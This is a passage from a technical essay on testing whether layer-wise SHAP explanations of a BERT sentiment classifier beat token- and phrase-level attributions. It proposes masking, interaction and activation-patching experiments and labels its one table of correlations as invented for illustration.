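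Jin and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the layers, because they apply the same idea to the same phrases in two ways. Sampling and Occlusion uses only the model's outputs, while their corrected contextual decomposition works inside the network. Sampling and Occlusion matched the phrase ratings better. They also compared each method's word scores with the weights of a simple linear classifier. On this test, Sampling and Occlusion did better on SST-2 (0.63 against 0.55), slightly worse on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses (0.70 against 0.72), and equally well on a task about relations between people and organisations (0.80 for both). Access to the layers therefore made no consistent difference when both methods scored the same units. However, this evidence covers only one pair of methods, and both comparisons measure plausibility more than faithfulness.

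### A test that separates units from layers

A fair test of layer-wise SHAP would compute four explanations of every review, one for each combination of unit and site. The correlations in this table are invented to illustrate how well each explanation might predict the effect of new edits.

| Scored units | Hidden in the text | Hidden after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Phrases | 0.55 | 0.56 |

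Thogesan and colleagues compare the top left cell with something like the bottom right one. With these numbers, the gain would be 0.16 and would seem to favour the layers, but switching to phrases in the text already provides 0.15 of it.

The phrases must not overlap, and "but" needs to be its own unit. The review about Parker and Donovan could have six units: the subject of the clause before "but", which includes "neither" and both names; the rest of that clause; "but"; "they bring"; "a fresh, quirky charm"; and "to the formula".

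Everything else should stay the same in all four cells. The scores would explain the log odds of "positive". One mask token would replace each hidden token, which keeps the text the same length. To hide a position after layer 6, the software would insert the hidden state that the same position has when the whole text is masked. The two sites would then share a reference, so their scores would have the same total.

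Each explanation would also get the same number of runs. Zafar and colleagues used 2,048 plus twice the number of units, or 2,094 for the review's 23 tokens. Six phrases have only 64 subsets, so their scores would be exact while the token scores would still contain noise. Repeating the token explanations with ten times as many runs would show how much of the phrases' advantage comes from better estimation.

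To compare the four cells, researchers could remove one or two phrases from each review and check which explanation best predicts the change in the class score. They would add up the token scores within each phrase so that every explanation scores the same phrases. SST-2's test set has about 200 sentences of the form "A but B", which would make the comparison far more reliable than three examples do.

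The edits should use more than mask tokens. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that the ranking of explanation methods changed significantly depending on how words were replaced. A second round could use fluent rewrites instead of masks. It would also help to report how masking shifts the classifier's predictions overall, a distortion known as missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a medical image classifier that becomes more likely to predict "healthy" when unimportant regions are masked, even though the tumour is still visible.

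Scores for single phrases can't show that "but" changes the weight of the clauses around it, so the test also needs an output-only explanation that includes interactions. For six phrases, the same 64 runs give all 15 pairwise interactions exactly. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also recommends using phrases or sentences to make interactions feasible to compute. For tokens, ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, could estimate the largest interactions. If phrase scores with interactions predict the effects of the edits as well as the layer scores do, capturing context is not a reason to use the layers.

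Testing explanations by how well they predict the effect of removing words favours the two computed from the text, because after layer 6 the hidden state at "charm" also contains information from other words. The layer scores should have a separate test.

### Predicting what happens inside the layers

A layer-based explanation should predict the effect of changing a particular layer. Researchers often test such effects with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) used this method on a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, including sentences with negation. The researchers could intervene at three positions in each of twelve layers. They tried some of these 36 places at random, then concentrated on the most promising one,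 the state of a single word after layer 3. Choosing a layer from the results is fine for exploration, but to test an explanation, researchers need to make the prediction before they intervene.

Contrast words are a suitable target because their effect seems to move through the network. *For What Reason?* (2026) found that in a Llama model, patching the position of "so" or "yet" changed the prediction only in early to middle layers, while patching the last position mattered in later ones. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) found the strongest effects of negation around layers 4 and 5. Unlike BERT, these models process text only from left to right, so BERT may well behave differently.

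The prediction for BERT could go as follows:

1. Build pairs of sentences of equal length, as Tigges and colleagues did for sentiment words. For example, "slow but charming" could be paired with "slow and charming". Keep only pairs in which the swap clearly changes the class score.
2. Compute layer-wise SHAP for the "but" sentence after every layer, and note where the score at the position of "but" falls. Suppose it is 0.5 after layer 4 and 0.1 after layer 6.
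3. Write down the prediction before changing anything inside the model. Here, other positions should collect the information from "but" mainly in layers 5 and 6.
4. Stop all other positions from attending to "but" in layers 5 and 6 only, then in layers 9 and 10 only. The first change should move the class score more.

Patching the state at "but" would be simpler than blocking attention, but layer-wise SHAP computes its scores by replacing hidden states, so the test would be too similar to the method.

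The class score should come from the fine-tuned classifier itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025) patches GPT-2 layer by layer and measures sentiment with a separate linear classifier trained on the model's final states. This is reasonable for a model without a sentiment output, but it doesn't show whether the model itself uses what the added classifier detects.

SHAP at the output makes no prediction about layers, so the layer scores need a different baseline here. One option is to predict each sentence's curve using the average curve over all the other sentences. If BERT always processes contrast words in layers 5 and 6, that prediction will be right each time, and computing a separate layer profile for every sentence adds nothing. Layer-wise SHAP improves on this baseline only if it predicts how one sentence differs from another.
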